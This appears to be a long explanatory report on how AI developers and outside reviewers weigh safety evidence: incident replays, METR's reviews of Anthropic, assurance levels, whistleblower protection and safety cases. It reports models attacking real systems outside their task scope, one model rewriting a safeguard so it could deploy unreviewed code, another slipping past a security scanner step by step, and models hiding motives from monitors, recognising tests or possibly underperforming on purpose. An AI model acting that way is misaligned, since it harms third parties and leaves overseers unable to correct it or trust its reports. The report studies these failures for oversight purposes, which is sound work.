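Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside its scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In AISI's replays, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. AISI left out GPT-6 Astra because the model too often suspected it was in a simulation.

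Anthropic thinks better training explains much of the improvement. It found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which is better evidence than comparing two models that differ in many ways. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 did well partly because it more often noticed that it might be in an alignment test. Both explanations could be true, and the replays can't show how much each contributed.

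Which restrictions this evidence justifies depends on how people use Mythos 5. AISI points out that its test conditions were unlike commercial use. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model by invitation for defensive security work, without the filters used on its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5. The lack of filters in the test is therefore less reason to discount the results for Mythos 5 than it would be for Fable 5. The evidence supports keeping Mythos 5 off long, unsupervised hacking tasks with open internet access, but it is a much weaker case for withdrawing the model from someone who uses it to review code under supervision.

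### Counting the runs that went well

After an incident, developers often search old logs for similar cases. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

Four in 481 million isn't a useful failure rate, because in most of those runs the model had no difficult hacking task and no route to the internet, so this kind of incident couldn't have happened. The rate should count only runs in which the model had the opportunity. AISI's 43 runs come much closer to that, although there are far fewer of them.

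Developers can also replay ordinary work instead of known incidents. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's simulations of ChatGPT conversations correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a problem would become more or less common. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applied the method to coding agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot because they run commands and change files.

OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and Sol each write a new last turn. Another model simulated the responses of the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the files. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI reports these results:

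| Result | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Runs that showed awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

If the models were equally likely to get serious flags, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The size of the improvement is less certain, with a plausible range of about 30% to 70%. Awareness of the test doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed that awareness.

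Astra got a serious flag about once in 1,600 tasks, so a company that runs 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about six serious flags daily. In one case, a safeguard blocked Astra from deploying unreviewed code, so it rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. The simulation shows that Astra is better than Sol at this work, but someone still has to decide whether its rate of serious flags is acceptable.

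### What simulated traffic can miss

Because only the last turn is new, the simulation can't show problems that build up over many hours of Astra's work. In an earlier case, an OpenAI model got past a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The tasks also came from OpenAI's staff, who probably use Codex differently from customers. In addition, people tend to give a more capable model harder work.

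Realism seems to be a smaller problem. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

The monitor is a bigger concern because it relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Suppose, using invented figures, that the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's. Sol's 73 flags and Astra's 34 would then correspond to about 91 and 85 real cases, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear. Transformer quotes OpenAI's warning that if Astra deliberately underperformed in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Anthropic found a related weakness in one of its monitors, which would have missed a Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target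 was simulated.

Rare events are also hard to rule out. Neither model received a level 4 flag, the most serious kind, but by the rule of three the rate of such flags could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. The conditions behind the Hugging Face intrusion, such as impossible tasks and missing safeguards, may almost never occur in everyday coding.

### When one incident is enough

One incident can justify a short hold if the log is genuine and a sound model would almost never do the same thing. Doubt about the cause greatly weakens the case for anything more permanent. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, that dangerous models attack outside targets in 10% of difficult hacking runs, and that other models do so in 0.01%. If a tester sees at least one attack in 50 runs, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 5% to about 91%. If there is also a 20% chance that the setup was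 so faulty that any model would have attacked, the same observation raises the probability to only about 20%.

In the earlier cost example, 20% was far above the threshold for a one-month hold and at the threshold for withdrawal. The developer should therefore pause the deployment, fix the setup and run the exercise again. Another attack in 50 new runs would raise the probability to about 98%, and 50 runs without an attack would lower it to about 0.1%, provided the model can't tell that it is in a replay. Unlike the original incident, the replay has a control and a known number of runs, so its result can count as a finding.

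Replays can also help decide when to end a halt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model that had got around its restrictions. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed some of the episodes with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. A model doesn't always misbehave again in a rerun, though, so a replay with no alerts may only mean that the model didn't misbehave that time. Running the same replays without the new monitoring would show how often the model repeats the misbehaviour.

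Waiting for a replay makes less sense while the harm is continuing, or if the company holding the logs has withheld some of them, as the DMV believed Cruise had done. A replay also needs a complete record of the model's instructions, files and tools.

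## Who checks the finding: reproduction and adversarial review

Developers usually hold the complete records needed to replay a test, and they often ran the original test themselves. Outsiders may therefore have no way to find a grading mistake behind a developer's report that its model is safe, and the developer may be the only one who can confirm a report of danger from an outside tester or an employee.

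### Reanalysis, reruns and new tests

Reanalysis means going through the original logs and calculations again. It can take only a few hours, and it catches mistakes in grading and arithmetic. In the deleted-files case, a second look at the logs showed that the user had asked for a clean-up in two of the three bad runs. In a real example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey about its model as evidence that the model couldn't automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

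A rerun with the same prompts, model and settings checks whether the result was a fluke. It won't catch a bug in the test setup, and it may miss a rare behaviour. If a model deletes files once in 200 runs on average, another 200 runs have a 37% chance of containing no deletions.

Testing the same claim with different tasks, tools and graders can take weeks, but it can show whether the claim holds outside the original setup. OpenAI and AISI each designed a test of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within scope, and they got nearly opposite results. Rerunning either test alone would not have revealed this disagreement.

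A short hold shouldn't require more than a quick reanalysis, because the other checks can happen during the hold. Before a developer restricts a model for months, the finding should be confirmed by a rerun, preferably by people who didn't run the original test. Permanent withdrawal should usually wait for a new test. If the model is already harming people, the developer should halt it first and do all the checks afterwards.

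### The claims that matter most are the hardest to check

In most of machine learning, researchers are expected to disclose more when a claim has larger consequences. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the reverse is often true in frontier AI safety, which they call an "evidential inversion". An ordinary image recognition result comes with code, model weights and a fixed set of test images, while a safety benchmark often comes with only a summary score. A red team's conclusion about weapons may be a few paragraphs with no protocol, and a conclusion about society-wide risks may have no traceable method.

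Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing the prompts that get weapons advice out of a model would help people who want that advice. So the proposal doesn't require authors to publish everything. The three tiers described earlier tie the strength of a claim to who can check it: anyone, only a confidential panel or approved auditors, or nobody outside the company. Claims in the last tier can't justify a release.

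Authors would list every safety claim in a paper with its tier and scope, including which version of the model they tested and whether its safeguards were on. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier. The confidential panel would have five to seven members from universities and government AI safety institutes. Members would have to step aside if they had worked with the authors in the past five years.

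The panel would start with at most five papers per conference cycle, far too few and too slow for release decisions. But a developer could apply the same rule in a release meeting by going through its safety argument claim by claim, asking who outside the company could check each one, and seeing whether the argument still works without the claims that nobody outside could check.

One objection is that companies would avoid the rule by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. This reply is only partly convincing, because a developer can justify releasing a model with a system card that no conference has reviewed. The rule would have more effect if regulators or customers adopted it too.

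Navaie looked for signs of independent checking in a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment. Four were about training models with human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim.

With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so outside checking could still be present in a quarter of the field's papers. Navaie also coded all the papers alone. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way. The measure is rather harsh on new papers, because other teams can rarely replicate a result before it is published. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations, but those discussions can't cover mistakes the authors missed.

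### Warnings that nobody can check

Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote their rule for claims of safety. A calculation suggests that the same discount can also apply to claims of danger, even though a tester with a genuine warning may not be free to share the logs.

Suppose there is a 3% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 4% of safe ones. If nobody can check the result, suppose there is also a 50% chance that whoever reports it would have said the same thing whatever the test found. The probability that the model is dangerous then becomes:

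| What the report says | If outsiders can check it | If nobody can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | 38% | 5% |
| The model is safe | 0.6% | 1.9% |

In the earlier example, the threshold was about 1% for a one-month hold and 20% for withdrawal. The warning would justify withdrawal if outsiders could check it, but only a hold if they couldn't. The reassuring report would allow a release only if outsiders could check it. Both reports get the same discount when outsiders can't check them, and either one leaves the model on hold because a hold does far less harm than a dangerous release. The developer should use that time to let outsiders check the report.

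The 50% figure won't be the same for everyone. A company gives up revenue when it reports that its own model is unsafe, so OpenAI's unpublished evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra deserves more trust than unpublished evidence in favour of releasing it would. But warnings can also serve a company's interests, as sceptics suspected when Anthropic described the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

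How much weight an unchecked warning deserves also depends on who is preventing the check. A tester who won't show the logs to anyone, even in confidence, should expect people to discount the warning. If the developer has the logs and won't share them, people should instead discount the developer's reassurance, because otherwise a company could weaken any warning by withholding the logs.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

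The most detailed public examples of adversarial review are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from the alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that no one had seen the model underperform on purpose during training.

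METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, that none of the nine routes to sabotage in Anthropic's report contributed much to it, and that the redactions were reasonable. But it disagreed with part of the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and METR replied that hiding a bad motive might not be complex. Training could teach a model to recognise a test, or to leave bad motives out of its written reasoning, without the model working this out in writing. Anthropic's tests would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour than the company thought.

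METR had no direct way to check Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into newer models. It wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees who hadn't seen them, but could interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent. METR wasn't allowed to publish the company's answers.

Even so, METR's questions exposed an error. Anthropic first answered that training had hardly rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

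Preparing evidence for outside reviewers can reveal mistakes before the reviewers read it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they found a set that their own scan had missed. It contained the fourth case of a Claude model attacking a real system.

METR has been more critical since then. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of that report. In May it found that Anthropic's argument about automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. METR would probably have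 disagreed that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

Reviews like METR's are hard to use when deciding whether to release a model. In both 2026 reviews, METR was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for some time without a major incident, and a developer can't have that evidence before release. The reviews also arrive late. By the time of the May review, Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which METR noted its review didn't cover.

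In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic now lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which METR had argued in both of its sabotage reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report.

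METR had far more access when it reviewed the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters more than the agreement for a decision to halt, because developers tie their commitments to thresholds.

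METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk in all four reviews whose findings are described here. This could be because Anthropic was right each time or because METR rarely rejects a conclusion. A developer could check by giving reviewers a report with serious errors planted in it and counting how many they catch, much as Anthropic tested its auditors with models trained to sabotage.

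### What outsiders may see and publish

The terms of outside access changed a lot in 2026, as these five arrangements show:

| Arrangement | What outsiders could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the pilot report (2025) | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers to questions | Review it before publication; it changed nothing |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | The model for ten business days, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit it |
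| METR on misalignment risk (October 2026) | Internal version of the risk report | Veto or redact it; it did neither |
| METR inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | Access like an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI (from November 2026) | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The September evaluation shows how limited a pre-release check can be. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran a few of its own tests. It worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on it.

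In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to study the private material and report their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

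OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Using several organisations makes it more likely that one will notice a problem the others overlook. But an agreed scope can leave gaps between assessors, and a company might prefer to keep its most worrying project out of every assessor's scope. Broad access like METR's at Anthropic is better for finding problems that nobody thought to ask about.

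In its first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable and could even be about safety, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

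METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Without that right, readers couldn't tell whether the redactions removed a few trade secrets or the report's main evidence. Under the three-tier rule, METR's conclusions would count as strong but qualified, since independent experts saw the evidence but the public can't.

When a release is close, delaying a finding can do more damage than redacting it. If an assessor finds a serious problem a week before launch and the company delays publication by a month, the public learns of it three weeks after launch. A contract could prevent this by letting assessors announce immediately that they have an unresolved concern, even if the details have to wait.

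Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks don't have the power to remove their supervisors.

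Gyges is right that METR can publish a warning but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model. Personal ties between METR and Anthropic should reduce trust in METR's reassurances more than in its warnings, because a reviewer who likes the company has little reason to invent a problem. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is another possible check, but the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that it had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

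### AI Assurance Levels

A reader who sees that outsiders "reviewed" a model can't tell whether they spent three weeks with a chatbot or a year inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. The dates in the table are their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible |
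|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks; use of the model and some private information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Differences between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, documents and staff | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
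| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception | Very little, if it works as intended | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. An audit's conclusions would lapse when something important changed, such as the model itself.

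METR's review of the 2025 pilot went further than AAL-1 in its use of internal documents, but it fell well short of AAL-2 because it included only one employee interview. METR's new access at Anthropic could support an AAL-2 audit if METR uses it to reproduce the company's tests.

The levels matter mostly for claims of safety. An auditor at AAL-1 might find no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but information the company didn't disclose could change that conclusion. If the same auditor gets a working attack out of the model in those three weeks, the finding stands regardless of what the company withheld. A regulator could therefore accept an AAL-1 finding of danger as grounds for a halt but require AAL-2 or higher before lifting the halt.

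### When employees raise the alarm

Auditors depend on employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about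 safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. An independent reviewer would have to check whether their jobs allowed the three to share what they did, and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

Punishing an employee who reports a problem can discourage other staff from reporting, whoever is right. Suppose that employees would report 80% of serious problems and never raise a false alarm. If nobody reports anything, the odds of a serious problem fall fivefold. If fear of dismissal lowers the reporting rate to 30%, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.4. The absence of complaints is therefore much weaker evidence of safety at a company that punishes reports, or seems to.

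California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That low standard makes sense because a report only starts an inquiry.

If a fired employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. However, SB 53 protects only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, although they may be best able to understand the problem. Extending the protection to reports made to evaluators the developer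 has given access would close this gap.

EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. If an employee suffers harm after making a protected report, the employer must prove that it was not retaliating.

### A contest or a joint inquiry

Courts test evidence by having each side attack the other's case. A safety review could work the same way, with one team arguing for release, another for a halt, and an independent panel deciding. Navaie recommends a similar check for research, in which an independent group assumes that a major safety claim is wrong and tries to disprove it. People look harder for flaws when finding them is their job, and a team assigned to argue for a halt doesn't have to worry about seeming disloyal.

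But advocates also hide the weak points in their own cases. In a dispute over a frontier model, the developer would control most of the evidence and could afford far more experts. The panel would have to decide technical questions between two sides trying to win. The same difficulty led American judges to screen expert testimony under *Daubert*.

METR's 2025 review was closer to a joint inquiry. Its staff and Anthropic's discussed drafts in a shared chat channel, and both documents changed as a result. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Much of this drop came from Anthropic fixing the problems. An adversarial review would have made the error about training pressure much harder to discover, because a company that expects an attack has good reason to answer only what it must.

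Reviewers who work closely with a company may soften their criticism without noticing. In its later reviews, METR addressed this by publishing two versions, one based on the report as first received and one that took Anthropic's corrections into account, and told readers to rely on the first. This keeps the benefit of cooperation while letting outsiders see how good the company's evidence was before anyone helped improve it.

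In most disputes over a halt, the two sides should probably establish the facts together and argue separately about what follows from them. They would share the logs, agree on the next test and write down before running it which results would change their minds. If they still disagreed, each would publish its own conclusion, and someone from neither side would decide. A full adversarial hearing takes weeks to prepare, so it suits a permanent withdrawal better than a hold that may end before the hearing begins.

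## Safety cases: combining the evidence

A developer close to a release may have a clean run of 520 prompts, a biology score just below its threshold, an unclear result from examining the model's internals and a fairly positive outside review. Someone has to judge these results together. In a safety case, the developer writes down its claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them, so that others can look for weak points. The UK's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and offshore oil and military aviation did so later.

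### The four parts

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- the objective, which is how safe the system has to be
- the argument that the system meets the objective
- the evidence for each step of the argument
- the scope, meaning who can use the system, with which safeguards and for how long

One illustrative objective for a safety case is a chance of less than 1 in 10 million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Testing can't establish a probability that low, so the developer needs a good argument as well as good test results.

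The argument is also the main difference between a safety case and a system card. A developer can fill a system card with test results and leave readers to judge what they mean, but in a safety case it has to explain why those results make the model safe enough. It must justify its own safety framework as well as show that it followed the framework, for example by explaining why a model below the capability threshold is safe to release. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

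The scope limits how long the argument remains valid. In the paper's example, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and software tools, and must write a new case once actual improvements exceed that margin.

### Three arguments for safety

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the possible arguments by what they depend on. The simplest is that the model can't cause the harm. If it couldn't help anyone make a weapon even with its safeguards removed, it doesn't matter how easily people can get around them.

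The developer can also argue that its safeguards are good enough, which requires showing that neither users nor the model can defeat them. OpenAI had to rely mostly on this argument to address hacking risks once it had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

The third argument is that the model could do harm but can be trusted not to. Good behaviour in tests supports this only if it continues in use. Users may collectively try harder than the testers did to elicit bad behaviour, or a rare input no tester tried may set it off. The model may also behave well only while it expects someone to check. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling out this last possibility would probably require fundamental research advances.

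They expect developers to move from the first argument towards the third as models become more capable. This shift makes a safety case harder to write, because an ability is easier to test than a disposition.

### A small worked case

Suppose a developer claims that, for the next six months, its model can't seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer could rest this claim on five premises, following the general structure in Clymer and colleagues' paper. The details here are invented.

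| Premise | Support | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The testers identified every important way the model could help | Interviews with weapons experts | A realistic route that they missed |
| 2. A model that can't do the test tasks can't give serious help by any of these routes | Experts judge the tasks easier than the real work | A model that fails the tasks but helps novices in a laboratory study |
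| 3. The model failed the tasks | It scored 30%, and the threshold is 50% | A serious grading error |
| 4. The tests brought out nearly all of the model's ability | Testers removed its refusals and trained it on worked examples | A method that gets a much higher score |
| 5. The model won't gain the ability within six months | The developer plans no further training and has allowed for better tools | An update or a new tool that adds more than expected |

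The claim depends on all five premises. Premises 3 and 4 together imply that the model can't do the tasks. Premise 2 extends that conclusion to the known routes to a weapon, premise 1 rules out other routes, and premise 5 covers the rest of the six months.

Three weeks after release, an outside researcher connects the model to a search engine for scientific papers and has it check its own answers. The model now scores 62%. This finding is a defeater, a reason to doubt part of the case. It undermines premise 4, because the original tests missed much of the model's ability. Premise 3 is still true, since the model did score 30% in the original tests, but that score is no longer good evidence of what the model can't do.

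The argument's conclusion depended on all five premises, so the developer had to support each of them, and the researcher needed to undermine only one. The researcher didn't have to know anything about weapons, find a missing route or propose a better test.

A defeater still has to affect the conclusion. If the researcher had found a grading error that raised the score from 30% to 34%, the developer could correct the figure and keep the argument. A developer can also give two separate arguments, such as that the model lacks the ability and that filters would block dangerous answers anyway, so that a challenger has to undermine both.

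### What a defeater doesn't prove

The score of 62% doesn't show that the model can help someone make a weapon, because the test tasks are easier than the real work. The developer has lost its reason for calling the model safe, but nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes the same point about safety cases in general. Some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the arguments for their safety had many flaws, so inferring danger from a bad argument is often wrong. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found Anthropic's argument inadequate but accepted the conclusion on other evidence.

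A defeater should therefore reopen the case. In the example, the developer could reply in several ways:

- It could show that the search engine had found the published answers, which would make the 62% meaningless.
- It could run a more realistic test, such as a study with novices in a laboratory.
- It could switch to the argument that its safeguards are good enough, and support the premises of that argument.
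- It could narrow the scope by blocking search tools, although users could still paste papers into the conversation.

Before release, the developer can wait until it has repaired the argument. After release, briefly restricting biology questions would probably be enough while the developer checks the new score. A recall would need evidence that the model really can help.

### How confidence combines

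Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each of the five premises and the doubts are unrelated. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so there is nearly a one in four chance that at least one is false, even though each looks solid on its own. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 99.8% sure of each premise.

The remaining 23% is the chance that the argument fails, which is larger than the chance that the model is dangerous. If the argument fails and there is then a 10% chance that the model can give serious help, the overall chance of danger is about 2.3%. In the earlier cost example, that was high enough to justify a one-month hold but far too low to justify withdrawal.

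Multiplying the five figures is correct only if the doubts are unrelated, and they rarely are. The same experts may have listed the routes to a weapon and judged the test tasks. If they misunderstood how people make weapons, premises 1 and 2 will both be false. This overlap makes the product too low. In the extreme case, the only possible mistake would make all five premises false, and the chance that they are all true is 95%.

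The product can also be too high if every figure depends on an assumption that the calculation leaves out. Suppose each 95% figure depends on the model having done its best in the tests, and there is a 10% chance that it underperformed on purpose. The chance that the whole argument holds then falls from 77% to about 70%.

Shared weaknesses matter most when a developer relies on two arguments to back each other up. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the doubts are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If half of each 10% comes from the same cause, such as a model that recognises tests and hides both what it can do and how it could get past the filters, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 5%.

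Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) criticise a similar assumption in road testing of self-driving cars, where the usual statistics treat failures as random and independent although some are neither. Researchers have proposed formal methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument, but NASA (2016) found that these can give implausible results. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI, lists quantifying confidence among the open problems. An overall figure of 77% probably shouldn't decide a release by itself. The figures for the individual premises are more useful because they help a team decide which premise to test next.

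### The Nimrod Review

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a safety case, finished only the year before. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 to produce, according to the official findings quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

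Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, and his 2009 Nimrod Review found that the people working on the safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They were writing the safety case to confirm that belief.

According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the plane's manufacturers. The crews and engineers who used the aircraft weren't involved, and few knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or not properly dealt with. The safety case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes.

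AI developers could easily make the same mistake. None of their earlier models has caused a catastrophe, so a team may assume from the start that the next one is safe anyway and treat the safety case as paperwork. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were at least evidence about the same aircraft, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he wanted to keep them. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would concentrate on managing risk. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's 2009 statement *Nimrod Review*. The British military still uses safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC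 Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod to teach common pitfalls.

The new name didn't last, but Clymer and colleagues have revived it for something different. They suggest that reviewers read a risk case, which argues that the model is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The history is a fair point, but it doesn't count much against the suggestion, because the Nimrod team badly needed someone whose job was to argue that the plane would catch fire.

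### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem extends beyond one bad document. After many people proposed safety cases as the answer to the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examined whether regulators should rely on them. In a 2014 summary of her objections, Leveson says that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers who read the argument suffer from the same bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's.

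Leveson's other objections are practical. A company can choose any kind of argument, so the regulator needs experts in all of them. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She also points out that little evidence shows safety cases work better than fixed rules, and that civil aviation has an excellent safety record with fixed rules.

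Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that the UK and Australia deal with confirmation bias by having a regulator rigorously challenge each safety case. Wilkinson, who helped develop the UK's offshore system, considers the Nimrod a seriously flawed example. Fixed rules have a similar weakness, because someone still has to show that following them makes a system safe. They work best when systems are very similar, as American nuclear submarines are. Wilkinson also cites a 2003 review of the UK system, which found that some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way until they had to write a safety case.

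Frontier AI models change too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, which favours safety cases. But Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias depends on a strong regulator, and no regulator yet reviews safety cases for frontier models before release. The staffing problem Leveson raises is easier to solve for a small number of frontier developers than it was for 3,500 oil installations, but it is probably harder to find reviewers who understand the models well enough and don't work for the developers.

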